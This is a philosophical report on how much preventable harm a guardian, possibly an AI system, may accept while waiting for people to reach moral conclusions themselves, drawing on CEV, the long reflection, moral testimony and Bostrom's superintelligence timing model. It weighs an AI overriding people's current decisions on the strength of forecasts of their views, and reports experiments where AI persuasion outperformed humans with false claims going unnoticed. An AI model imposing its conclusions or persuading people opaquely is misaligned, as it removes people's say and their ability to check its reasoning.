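# How much preventable harm can be accepted so that people reach moral conclusions themselves?

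## The question, an example and the terms

Someone who reaches a moral conclusion before other people can act on it at once or wait until the others reach it by their own thinking. If the conclusion is that a common practice kills beings who matter, waiting can let more of them die. The question, which belongs to moral philosophy, is how much preventable harm it is right to accept so that people reach the conclusion themselves, and whether any principle determines the amount.

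In an example this report calls the waiting case, a guardian (a ruler, an institution or an AI system) is 90% confident that a common practice is gravely wrong because it kills beings who count morally. Most people think these beings don't count. The guardian can end the practice today. If it waits, ten million people will reach the same conclusion in ten years through their own experience and argument, and will stop the practice themselves. Until then, the practice will kill 1,000 of these beings every year.

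Ten years of waiting means 10,000 deaths. The guardian has no doubt that the deaths will happen. Its doubt is about whether they matter in the way it believes, and at 90% confidence the expected number of deaths that count is

0.9 × 10 × 1,000 = 9,000.

That is about one death for every 1,111 of the ten million people. The total is proportional to each input, so it drops to 5,000 at 50% confidence and doubles to 18,000 if people need twenty years instead of ten. It is also an average, because the guardian faces a 90% chance that 10,000 deaths count and a 10% chance that none do.

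The case makes three simplifying assumptions. The first is that the guardian's forecast is correct, although no real forecast of moral opinion is certain to be. The second is that the 90% already includes any evidence from the fact that so many people will come to agree. The third is that ending the practice today takes away all ten million people's chance to reach the conclusion for themselves. This is the most doubtful of the three, since people can go on arguing about a practice after it has stopped.

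The ten million are the *authors*, because their reflection is at stake, and the beings who die in the meantime are the *victims*. The authors stand to gain a *self-authored moral conclusion*, which is a view they hold because of their own reasoning and experience, not because somebody dictated or imposed it. In *moral deference*, a person adopts a moral view because someone else holds it, without grasping the reasons. Unless a self-authored conclusion has some value that deference lacks, there is nothing to weigh against the harm of waiting, and the guardian should act. *Preventable harm* is the suffering or death that would not occur if the guardian acted now instead of waiting.

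### Where the question comes from

The question in this form grew out of an argument about what to do with very powerful AI. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) sought a goal that programmers could give an AI far more capable than themselves without making their own moral mistakes permanent. He proposed that the AI should work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had matured longer together, and then act where those wishes agree. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in Yudkowsky's sense of "volition", Fred wants box B. People can also be wrong about moral questions, and working out what they would want then takes much more extrapolation.

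The essay already contains both sides of the waiting case. Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation to run far enough ahead to find practices that seem normal now but that people will later regard as crimes, as happened with slavery. Keeping chimpanzees in cages is one of his candidates. He thought the AI should not wait until people are horrified: "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". On that principle, an AI in the guardian's position would end the practice today if its forecast of the authors' views was firm enough.

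But Yudkowsky also wanted humankind to stay in charge of its own future. He guessed that people would want only "emergency first aid" from such an AI, and that it shouldn't argue with them or even show them its reasoning, because "We should invent our own philosophies". He was stricter still about what ordinary people may do to each other. He thought a friend's disagreement should be final once they have heard the argument, because humans are bad at guessing what others would want on reflection and too fond of meddling. His essay gives no rate for trading one concern against the other. He meant the procedure as a starting point, and what people turned out to want might well replace it.

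Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, discusses whether the AI should extrapolate the wishes of all mammals along with those of living humans. It argues against this, partly because the belief that mammals matter could be an error, and partly because people who would come to care about animals on reflection will have that concern counted anyway. A small minority who cared strongly might be enough to protect the animals. So where the victims' moral standing is in dispute, as it is in the waiting case, their safety depends on what the people whose wishes are extrapolated would eventually think of them.

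The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill proposed what they call the long reflection, which leans the other way, towards waiting. In Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), humanity first reduces the risk of its own destruction to a very low level, then takes its time to decide what kind of future would be best before it does anything it can't undo. *Reading List Preview* (2022) quotes the passage on the aim, which is to find the true answer to moral questions if they have one. Failing that, the aim is the answer people would converge on under ideal reflection, and failing that, the best available settlement between the remaining views. Estimates of the time needed in EA Forum's *Long reflection* range from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's million years.

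*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects the relevant parts of two 2018 interviews in which MacAskill explained the idea. In his account, AI systems could do moral philosophy and offer people arguments, but humans would keep making the judgments about right and wrong, or hand them over to machines only gradually. He thinks telling a clever AI to work out what is right and then do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do", even though he has sympathy for the view that there are moral facts to find. He worries that people today are probably making moral mistakes as bad as Aristotle's defence of slavery. He also points out that a delay of 10,000 years would be very short for a civilisation that may last for billions.

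That comparison works less well for deaths during the delay than for a delay in settling the stars, because a long future afterwards doesn't reduce the number of deaths. If the wait in the example lasted 10,000 years instead of ten, the expected toll would be nine million, nearly one death for each of the original authors. MacAskill isn't proposing to leave known killing alone, and he suggests that humanity might deal with poverty and other urgent problems on the way. But wrongs that nobody has recognised yet, which are his own reason for wanting the reflection, would continue until people discovered them through it.

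### Can anyone wait without deciding?

The most common objection to the long reflection is that nobody could set one up without first making the irreversible decisions it is supposed to examine. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker (2020) argues that removing the danger of nuclear war might take a world government, or one state with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and that people would want to reflect before choosing either. They would also want to reflect before enhancing human intelligence, which MacAskill imagines may happen before the long reflection begins. Once it was under way, any group that abandoned it and reached the stars first could gain enormously. Everyone would know this, and Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could hold them all back. He adds that many of the people who lived through the reflection would be worse off for it.

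The economist Robin Hanson's attack, *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021), is broader. In the excerpts in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he argues that many small choices ordinarily add up, within a few decades, to social changes that no one could reverse without enormous resources. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far more control than preventing a nuclear war. People would also get used to a static world, and if ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. One defender in the same discussion replied that a long reflection could allow changes that are merely very hard to reverse and forbid only those that are irreversible in principle. The response was that, given unlimited resources, hardly anything short of extinction is irreversible in principle. That seems right, so the defender's rule would forbid very little.

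MacAskill concedes part of this. In the extracts from *What We Owe the Future* that Hanson discusses in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he describes a lock-in paradox, in which people have to fix some institutions and ideas in place to prevent a more complete fixing of values later. By 2026 he preferred the term "viatopia", a condition from which society can steer itself towards something good. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, the model is the US Constitutional Convention, which settled a process for making decisions and left the outcomes open. This is an improvement, though somebody still has to choose the process. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill expects the variance in how good or bad the future could be to shrink by about a third this century, so a fair amount may be settled before people have reflected much.

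Reflection can still be valuable, but this undercuts the idea that waiting is the cautious choice because it keeps every option open. In the waiting case, a guardian who ends the practice can allow it again later if the argument turns out to be bad, but can't bring back the 10,000 people who die during the ten years of waiting. Acting also causes a permanent loss, because people can't go back and become the ones who ended the practice. The guardian therefore still has to decide how much harm to accept so that people can reach moral conclusions themselves.

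### What an exchange rate would be

Let A be the self-authorship lost if the guardian acts, and H the expected harm that acting prevents. The simplest way to measure A is to count the authors who lose their chance, treating each loss as equal. The simplest measure of H is the expected number of deaths that count. In the waiting case, A is 10,000,000 and H is 9,000.

An exchange rate in the strict sense is a constant amount of harm, r, worth accepting per unit of self-authorship preserved. The guardian waits when H is less than r × A. The break-even rate in the waiting case is one death per 1,111 authors. Someone who would accept one death per 1,000 authors has a limit of 10,000 deaths and waits, while someone who would accept one per 2,000 has a limit of 5,000 and acts. In a looser sense, an exchange rate is any rule that sets the acceptable amount of harm in each case, even if the rate varies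 between cases.

Constant and varying rates can give different verdicts when the case changes size. Under a constant rate only the proportion of deaths to authors matters, so one million authors and 900 deaths must get the same verdict as ten million authors and 9,000 deaths. Now suppose, using invented figures, that the rate is one death per 1,000 authors for the first million authors and one per 2,000 after that. With one million authors the limit is 1,000 deaths, so the guardian waits. With ten million the limit is 5,500 (1,000 plus 4,500), so the guardian acts, although the proportion of deaths to authors is the same. A varying rate is acceptable if there is a reason for it to vary, and to vary in that particular way.

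Three kinds of view give the guardian a rule:

- Lexical priority for self-authorship: wait whenever A > 0.
- A threshold: wait until H passes some level T, then act.
- Weighing: wait when v(A) > w(H).

*Lexical priority* is a ranking in which any amount of one consideration outweighs every amount of another, so under the first rule H never affects the decision. The opposite ranking puts harm first, so the guardian acts whenever H is above zero.

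The second rule comes from *threshold deontology*. A *constraint* morally forbids treating someone in a certain way even when doing so would produce a better outcome. Threshold deontologists hold that constraints bind until the harm of respecting them is bad enough. If the threshold T is 5,000, the guardian acts, but if T is 20,000, it waits. The number of authors, A, makes no difference as long as there is at least one, unless T rises with A.

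In the third rule, v(A) stands for how much the lost self-authorship matters and w(H) for how much the harm matters, on a common scale. The constant rate is the special case in which v(A) is r × A and w(H) is H. *Pluralist weighing* is the view that several values matter in their own right and none has fixed priority. Most of its defenders don't think anyone could write these functions down and would leave the balance to judgement, so v(A) and w(H) are only labels for what they would be judging.

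### Three tests

The first test is for *fanatical deference to process*. We hold A fixed and raise the harm from 1,000 deaths a year to a million and beyond. A view fails if it requires the guardian to wait no matter how many people die. The second test is for *complete disregard of autonomy*. We reduce the harm until waiting would result in only one slight injury, with ten million people about to work the matter out for themselves. A view also fails if it holds that their doing so could never justify accepting even that injury.

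Any constant rate above zero passes both, so passing them does little to limit how many deaths can be accepted. In the waiting case, a rate of one death per ten authors would let the guardian accept a million deaths, while a rate of one per ten million would let it accept one.

The third test is therefore needed to rule out arbitrary figures. A rate or a limit is *principled* if it follows from the reasons for valuing self-authorship and for preventing harm. If someone first decides that 9,000 deaths would be tolerable and then announces a threshold of 10,000, they have only restated their own verdict and given nobody else a reason to share it.

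## What is lost when people do not reach a moral conclusion themselves

An exchange rate can follow from the reasons for valuing self-authorship only if those reasons are clear. Philosophers have given several, which are easy to confuse. Someone who hopes that the ten million authors will work the matter out themselves may want them to understand why the practice is wrong, or may just want them to stay in charge of their own lives. The guardian could damage one of these goods without damaging the other.

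### Fewer mistakes

One common reason for letting people reflect is that they may make fewer mistakes, or notice their mistakes sooner. In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people can correct their errors through discussion and experience, so a society that silences discussion loses its means of finding out that it is wrong. The German Enlightenment writer Gotthold Ephraim Lessing worried that conclusions people take from others don't last. In *The Education of the Human Race* (available in translation from GHDI, an archive of German historical documents), he held that revelation gives people nothing their own reason couldn't reach, but gives them the most important things sooner. Even so, he thought the first human's idea of a single God could not stay intact for long, because it was "imparted and not acquired by independent thought". Once people began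 to reason about it, they divided it into many gods.

Both claims are instrumental, and both matter if the guardian could be wrong or the practice could return once the guardian stopped enforcing the ban. But an error that reflection would have caught is a harm, so the guardian should count it with the other harms. To see whether self-authorship has value of its own, suppose the guardian is certainly right and the practice would never return. If nothing would be lost by acting today, reflection was valuable only as a way to avoid mistakes.

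### Understanding why the practice is wrong

*Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (Hills 2009) gives an influential account of what people lack when they defer to others on moral questions, and *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) restates it along with the main objections. Hills's opening example, which is close to the waiting case, is a person who wonders whether it is permissible to eat meat. Nobody minds if she takes a friend's word on whether animals can suffer, but it seems odder for her to take the friend's word that eating them is wrong and think no further about it, even if the friend is right and she comes to know it that way.

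What she lacks, according to Hills, is *moral understanding*, a grasp of why a moral claim is true. Let p be the claim that the practice is wrong, and q the reason why it is wrong. To understand why p, a person must judge that p is true and that q is the reason, and in suitable circumstances she must be able to:

- follow someone else's explanation of why p;
- explain why p in her own words;
- draw the conclusion p from q;
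- draw a similar conclusion, p′, from a similar reason, q′;
- give q as the explanation when she learns that p;
- give q′ as the explanation when she learns that p′.

An author with these abilities could recognise a different practice that is wrong for the same reason, which an author who has only heard that this practice is wrong might not be able to do. Hills compares moral understanding to know-how, such as knowing how to swim, which people acquire by practice and usually can't get from being told something true. The list also suggests that understanding comes in degrees, since a person may manage familiar cases but not unfamiliar ones.

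Hearing the answer early doesn't stop anyone from developing these abilities later. Most people today have never lived in a slave society, and many can explain well why slavery was wrong. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* gives some reason for doubt, because it criticises Hills's account for leaving out the importance of first-personal experience. Perhaps people who live with a practice and slowly turn against it learn something that no explanation could teach them. If so, ending the practice today would keep people from learning it. But here the experience consists of taking part in the killing, so it is hard to regret that people would miss it.

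Understanding also has some instrumental value. The first reason Hills gives for wanting it is that it enables people to judge other cases correctly.

### Acting for the right reasons

Hills's other reason is *moral worth*, which an action has when it is right and the person does it for the reasons that make it right. In Kant's example, two shopkeepers give correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest, and only the first shopkeeper's action has moral worth. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives correct change because somebody told him it was right. His motives may be good, but he is responding to what he was told and not to the reasons against cheating, so she thinks his action is right but lacks moral worth.

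Julia Markovits disagrees, arguing that a patient who takes a medicine because a doctor tells her to has a good reason to take it and seems to act well. Hills answers that the doctor has expertise the patient lacks, and that Markovits's account doesn't easily capture this difference. This is a fair point about the doctor, but it doesn't show that the patient's action has no worth. An author who cares about not killing beings who matter, and trusts the guardian about which beings those are, could deserve some credit as well, though less than someone who had seen for herself which beings matter.

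Robert Howell thinks the problem lies in the character of the person who defers to others. He holds that virtue requires beliefs, feelings and motives that fit together, and someone who defers may know that she ought to help the needy without feeling any inclination to do it. Hills replies that the same can happen to people who "just see" that something is right, and that accepting a true judgment on trust may be the first step towards developing the feelings and motives.

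If the guardian ends the practice first, people lose the chance to earn credit for ending it themselves, though they could still earn credit for not reviving it once the guardian has stepped aside. But it is strange to let more victims be killed to protect that chance. People can earn credit for ending the practice only because they are still doing the killing. A boy who regularly beats his brother would deserve some praise for stopping of his own accord, but no parent would let the beatings continue so that he could earn it.

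### Judging, practising and searching

Judging for oneself may also be a duty. In *What is Enlightenment?* (1784), Kant blamed people who can't use their own understanding without someone else's direction, if the cause is a lack of courage rather than a lack of reason. Their laziness, he wrote, makes it easy for others to set themselves up as their guardians. Robert Paul Wolff used the idea to argue against state authority in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970). He argued that people are responsible for what they do, and that taking responsibility means working out what is right. An autonomous person may therefore do what someone else commands, but not because it was commanded. Wolff concluded that this duty conflicts with any state's claim to a right to obedience, except possibly in a direct democracy where everyone agrees.

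A guardian that blocks the practice doesn't make anyone break this duty. The people it stops can still judge the matter for themselves and conclude that the guardian is wrong. Kant thought that officers and taxpayers must obey but remain free to criticise their orders and taxes in public. A guardian that asks people to believe what it tells them without giving reasons threatens the duty more. On Wolff's view, a person either decides for herself or lets someone else decide, so there is little room to fulfil the duty in part, although she can fulfil it well or badly.

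In the third chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill compared the mental and moral faculties to muscles, which get stronger only with use. He thought that people who do something merely because others do it give those faculties no exercise. If the guardian settles one question, ten million people lose one opportunity for practice, but if it settles every moral question as it arises, they may have no opportunities left. The same intervention could therefore take away more self-authorship when fewer questions remain open, and this would be a principled reason for the acceptable amount of harm to vary from case to case.

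Lessing went further in *A rejoinder* (1778), writing that if God offered him all truth in one hand and in the other only the constant drive to search for it, with the condition that he would always go wrong, he would choose the search. As advice to the guardian, this would mean never giving anyone an answer, however much harm that allowed. But Lessing was choosing for himself, and nobody else would suffer from his errors. His preference also fails to explain why it matters that the authors *reach* the conclusion, since finding the answer in ten years will end their search just as being told it would.

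### Having the last say and living by one's commitments

In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017), the philosopher David Enoch separates two concerns that are usually both called autonomy. *Sovereignty* is having the last say. Enoch's daughter sometimes won't pass him the salt at dinner because she worries about his health. If he insists and she still refuses, she fails to respect his autonomy, even though salt has nothing to do with his deep commitments. *Non-alienation* is being able to live by those commitments. An unconscious Christian Scientist, whose faith opposes medical treatment, needs a blood transfusion. He can't make decisions, so his sovereignty is hardly at stake, but doctors who give him the blood override something central to who he is.

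Both concerns are matters of degree. Enoch holds elsewhere that the more control a person has over her life, the more autonomous it is. In *Autonomy as Non‐alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics* (2022), he assumes, as many others do, that autonomy makes a life better, other things being equal.

The distinction matters for Yudkowsky's idea of acting now on the views people will predictably come to hold. Enoch argues that hypothetical consent (the fact that someone *would* agree under suitable conditions) can sometimes answer the concern about alienation. It can't answer the concern about sovereignty, because if the decision about the salt is his, only the decision he actually makes counts. In the waiting case, the forecast is some evidence that ending the practice wouldn't go against people's deep commitments. It isn't conclusive, since ten years of new experience may change those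 commitments as well as reveal them. The forecast also doesn't answer the concern about sovereignty, because people haven't agreed yet.

Whether the authors have any sovereignty to lose here depends on whether the victims count morally, which is the point in dispute. People have the last say over the salt in their own food but not over whether someone else lives, whatever freedom they may have to do wrong in other ways. So if the victims count, the guardian takes away no decision that belonged to the authors, but if they don't, it takes one away from ten million authors for no good reason. On this reading, the guardian should apply its 90% confidence that the victims count to both sides of the comparison. The 10% chance that ten million authors lose a say they were entitled to amounts to an expected one million losses, and the break-even rate moves from one death per 1,111 authors to one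 per 111.

There is also a political reading, on which a people is entitled to decide together whom its laws protect. On this reading, the people would lose something if a guardian decided for them, even if the guardian were right about the victims.

### What each kind of intervention takes away

The guardian could use its conclusion in several ways. It could announce the answer without giving reasons and leave people to believe it or not. It could impose what follows from the answer, for instance by making people pay to look after the beings they used to kill. It could manipulate people into agreement with false stories or hidden pressure. Or it could prevent the killing and leave everything else, including the argument about the practice, as it was. In the table, "delay" means people can still get the good later.

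| Good | Telling people the answer | Imposing the results | Manipulating people into it | Only stopping the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral understanding | Delay at most | Delay at most | Loss while the deception lasts | Little or no delay |
| Moral worth | Loss or reduction if people act on trust | Loss for whatever they do under compulsion | Loss if they act on false reasons | Loss of the credit for ending the practice |
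| Judging for oneself | Loss if people defer | No loss | Loss | No loss |
| Exercise of the faculties | Some loss | Some loss | Loss | Little loss |
| The search | Loss if people stop looking | No loss | Loss while the deception lasts | No loss |
| Sovereignty | No loss | Loss | Loss | Loss only if the practice was theirs to decide |
| Non-alienation | No loss | Depends on their deep commitments | Depends on their deep commitments | Depends on their deep commitments |

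Manipulation does the most damage, even though it requires no force. People who believe a false story have a wrong explanation for a true conclusion, and because they think they worked it out themselves, they have no reason to look for a better one. Preventing the killing does much less damage. People may think about a practice less once it has stopped, but they keep the evidence. If they would still understand by the end of the ten years why it was wrong, the intervention doesn't deprive them of moral understanding. Little would then be left to weigh against 9,000 expected deaths except people's credit for stopping and, on the political reading, their right to decide.

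Counting the ten million people is also not enough to measure what is lost. Lost understanding does seem to add up across people, because one person's grasp of a reason is no substitute for another's, but some people lose more than others. Someone who would have gone along with the majority in the tenth year without much thought loses less than someone who would have argued her way there. Losses of practice and searching also add up across people and vary between them.

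Sovereignty over a law, by contrast, is shared. If ten million people would have settled the matter by a vote, the guardian takes away one collective decision, in which each of them had a ten-millionth share. But if each person would have decided only whether to take part in the practice herself, the guardian takes away ten million decisions. Individuals also bear the loss of non-alienation, but it falls mainly on people for whom the practice is central, and there may be few of them.

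Moral worth and the duty to judge are the hardest of these to add up into a total. Wolff's duty requires each person to make up her own mind, but it doesn't require a guardian to bring about as many independent judgments as possible, much less to let others die to raise that number. Moral worth is hard to total for a similar reason, since more people could earn credit if more of them had joined in the killing.

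### Should people take better advice?

If the guardian only tells people its conclusion, it matters whether they ought to defer to it. Enoch defended deference in *A defense of moral deference* (2014). He argues that people who are morally uncertain must, other things being equal, minimise the risk of acting wrongly. When someone else is more likely than they are to be right about a moral question, relying on that person's judgment lowers the risk. He concludes that deferring is sometimes permissible, sometimes admirable, and sometimes morally required.

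Suppose, with invented figures, that an author judges questions of this kind correctly 60% of the time and her adviser 90% of the time. Following her own judgment instead of the adviser's raises her risk of acting wrongly from 10% to 40%. When the question is whether a practice kills beings who matter, she keeps her independence but the victims bear the extra risk.

A defender of moral understanding can reply that other things aren't equal, because a person who defers gives up the chance to use her own understanding. Hills argues that it can be rational to aim at understanding even if this means turning down knowledge. But in 2013 she also thinks that, although a fully virtuous person would rarely defer, some people should because their own judgment is too poor. Karen Jones's example of Peter, which Hills discusses, supports this. Peter sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising subtle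 cases of it, and Jones thinks he should have accepted women's word that certain men were sexist even when he couldn't see why.

The reply from understanding has a further weakness. *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a blog post, grants that being told the answer gives a person at best knowledge, not understanding, but points out that ignoring reliable testimony may not give her any more understanding. She can accept the answer, act on it and keep looking for the reasons. She would lose understanding by deferring only if having the answer made her stop looking. Paulina Sliwa denies that deference is even the problem in many of the standard examples. A person who has to ask whether it is wrong to kill the innocent troubles us because he didn't know, and he is better off for accepting the answer.

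Enoch's argument is stronger when other people's lives are at stake. An author who stops today because she trusts the guardian can still learn why she was right to stop, but if she waits until she understands, her understanding won't compensate anyone who dies in the meantime. But his argument is about how she should respond to advice from someone she has good reason to trust, and it doesn't establish that anyone may force her to follow that advice. It also assumes that she can tell who the better judge is, and Hills notes that moral experts have no accreditation and that people disagree a great deal about ethics. The guardian's 90% confidence in its own conclusion doesn't give the authors a reason to share it.

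### When help becomes replacement

An adviser can help to varying degrees without just stating a verdict, by supplying facts, asking questions, pointing out an inconsistency, or making the full case for one side. Hills does not object to moral advice that people assess critically, and MacAskill would have AI systems give such advice during his long reflection. Yudkowsky would give them a much smaller role.

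If good questions and arguments brought the ten million people to their conclusion in two years instead of ten, expected deaths in the waiting case would fall from 9,000 to 1,800. The conclusion would still be their own if they held it because of reasons they understood, even if they first heard those reasons from someone else. But it would be hard to know whether they had understood the reasons.

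Recent experiments suggest that people have difficulty judging this about themselves. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

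The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than they did. Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, but they still shifted opinion by 4.1 points less than the AI did. The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and as slowly as the debaters.

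The amount of information seems to explain most of the AI's advantage. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75%. Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why more claims persuade more. Each claim may persuade people a little further, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing. In either case, people could be responding to reasons. But they may also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, in which case they are deferring without knowing it.

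The participants were poor judges of accuracy. The number of false claims a persuader made was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people's feeling that they had learned a lot.

Most of the change in opinion also faded. When the researchers contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. Lessing might have expected this of conclusions that people took from someone else. But the experiments had no group that reached the same views unaided, so they don't show that conclusions last longer when people reach them themselves. They also dealt with policy questions, and the AI was instructed to persuade people, not to help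 them think. An AI designed to ask questions and present both sides might do much better.

Still, if people can feel that they have learned a lot from false claims, that feeling doesn't prove that the guardian's help has left the thinking to them. A more demanding check, based on Hills's list of abilities, would be to ask an author about a practice the AI never mentioned and see whether she can work out for herself if it is wrong, and why.

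## The harm that waiting allows and who bears it

The guardian has to weigh what people gain by reaching the conclusion themselves against the harm that waiting allows. The figure of 9,000 expected deaths is based on two assumptions, that ending the practice would stop all the killing and that it would do no harm of its own. If either is false, the net harm from waiting is lower.

### Counting the harm

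The harm of waiting includes only what acting now would prevent. If a ban stopped 80% of the killing and the rest went on in secret, 2,000 of the 10,000 deaths would happen whatever the guardian did, so only the other 8,000 count as harm from waiting.

The guardian also has to subtract the harm it would do by acting. Some of this harm occurs only if the guardian is mistaken about the victims. For example, if it imprisons people who defy the ban and the victims don't count morally, it has imprisoned people who did nothing wrong. Other harm occurs even if the guardian is right. If the banned practice supplies a medicine, some patients will die without it.

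Let p be the guardian's confidence, L the number of deaths that acting would avert, E the harm it does only if it is mistaken, and C the harm it does either way, all measured in deaths. The expected harm that waiting allows is then

H = p × L − (1 − p) × E − C.

Suppose, using invented figures, that wrongful imprisonment would be as bad as 5,000 deaths and that 300 patients a year would die without the medicine, or 3,000 over ten years.

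| | 90% confidence | 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths that count | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| After subtracting the expected cost of error | 8,500 | 4,000 |
| After also subtracting deaths from the lost medicine | 5,500 | 1,000 |
| Authors per death at break-even | 1,818 | 10,000 |

Lowering the guardian's confidence by a third cuts H by more than four-fifths. At 60% confidence, if wrongful imprisonment were as bad as 7,500 deaths instead of 5,000, H would be zero and the guardian would have no reason to act.

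E and C cover only ten years, because after that people would end the practice themselves and lose the medicine anyway. E also leaves out ten million people's loss of a say if the guardian is mistaken, because that loss already counts in favor of self-authorship. Counting it again as a harm would make waiting look better than it is.

Waiting can even reduce expected harm if the guardian learns something in the meantime. Leaving the medicine aside, suppose that one year of inquiry would settle whether the victims count. At 60% confidence, acting today prevents a net 4,000 expected deaths. Waiting a year and then acting only if the victims do count prevents 0.6 × 9,000 = 5,400, with no risk of punishing innocent people. The guardian should then wait even if self-authorship has no value. But at 90% confidence, waiting a year prevents 8,100 expected deaths and acting today prevents 8,500, so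 on grounds of harm alone the guardian should act today.

### When the authors pay and when the victims do

The same number of deaths can call for different responses depending on who dies. In *Harm to Self* (1986), the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that competent adults are sovereign over decisions that mainly affect themselves, much as a state is sovereign over its territory. On this view, even minor interference violates that sovereignty. A person's right to decide takes precedence over her own good, so nobody may override it, however much she would benefit.

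If the practice were a dangerous sport that killed only its players, Feinberg wouldn't weigh their deaths against their freedom. But he did allow interference when a choice isn't voluntary enough, for instance because the person doesn't know the facts. So the guardian could stop the players long enough to make sure they understood the danger, but would then have to let them play.

Feinberg accepted that the law may prevent people from harming others. When a guardian waits for people to reach a moral conclusion themselves, those people aren't the ones who die. So if the victims count morally, his argument gives the guardian no reason to wait. The victims also haven't consented to the risk, and if they are animals, they can't.

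The guardian might say that it would be allowing these deaths, not causing them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that such distinctions matter morally in themselves. In his example, Maria has to choose between her own life and Wilfred's. In one version she can save herself by not rescuing him, and in the other she can save herself only by running him over. Many people think she may save herself in the first version but must die rather than kill him in the second. Carlsmith asks to whom the distinction matters, since Wilfred dies either way and would not give up anything he values to die one way rather than the other.

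One answer is that Wilfred has reason to care about being *wronged*, and Maria wrongs him only if she runs him over. Carlsmith thinks this is circular, because it assumes the difference between killing and letting die that it is supposed to explain.

A victim in the waiting case could put Carlsmith's question to the guardian, and "I only allowed it" would be a poor answer. But Carlsmith asks only that a distinction reflect something that *somebody* has reason to care about, and people have reason to care about reaching moral conclusions themselves. His argument therefore doesn't rule out that interest, but the guardian can't use "I only allowed it" as an excuse for not weighing it against the victims' lives.

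Defenders of constraints can reply that a constraint need not be justified to each person it fails to protect. For example, a surgeon may not kill a healthy person and use her organs to save five patients. This rule does not help the five when they need the organs, but the surgeon owes it to the healthy person to follow it, because the five have no right to use her body.

This is a good reply when the constraint protects a bystander, but it is weaker here because the constraint would protect the people doing the killing, and stopping them doesn't use them as a means of saving anyone. A general rule against imposing moral conclusions by force might still be justified because rulers are often wrong. People can accept such a rule in advance if any of them might one day be the target of a mistaken ruler. But animals will never reach moral conclusions themselves, so if they are the victims, they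 suffer the harm the rule allows and get nothing from it.

### Why the totals are not the price

People also ask this question about harms far larger than the one in the waiting case. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* estimates that about 62 million people die each year. The UN Inter-agency Group for Child Mortality Estimation estimated that 4.8 million children under five died in 2023. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, people slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens.

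Most of the 62 million deaths result from diseases of old age, which today's medicine couldn't prevent whatever moral conclusions people reached. Many of the children's deaths are preventable. About 37 of every 1,000 children born worldwide die before they are five, compared with about five in high-income countries. If the whole world matched those countries, roughly four million fewer children would die each year. Nearly everyone already agrees that it is bad when children die, but people dispute whether those in rich countries must pay far more to prevent it. A guardian who made them pay could prevent some of the four million deaths, though wars, weak governments and shortages of trained staff would limit how many. Only the deaths the guardian could prevent would result from letting taxpayers make up their own minds.

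Animal slaughter is closer to the waiting case because people disagree about whether the victims count. A worldwide ban could avert nearly all of it. Farmers would stop breeding the animals, so the ban would prevent suffering and killing but wouldn't give animals longer lives. A guardian in one country could avert much less. If that country slaughtered a billion animals a year and 30% of production moved abroad after a ban, the ban would avert 700 million deaths a year, or 420 million if discounted for 60% confidence that the animals count. Someone would still have to decide how bad each of these deaths is compared with a human death.

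### What Bostrom's model prices

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes a detailed attempt to measure the harm of delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He asks when launching it would be best for people alive today. He takes a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of existing people, and leaves future generations for later work. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. A patient who waits may get a better surgeon, but may also die before the operation.

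In his simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never do. Without it they live another 40 years on average. With it, he assumes, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. This result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be one in three.

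A second model allows people to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), x₀ the risk if they launch now, and s the rate at which research reduces it. The best delay in years is

t = (1/s) × ln[x₀(m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if that is negative. Suppose research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, so that s is about 0.105. With a starting risk of 20%, the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give a best delay of 8.1 months, and with a starting risk of 50% they give 9.4 years. Either way the launch comes when the risk has fallen to about 19%. If people also care less about later years of life, discounting them by 3% a year, the delay of 8.1 months becomes 2.6 years.

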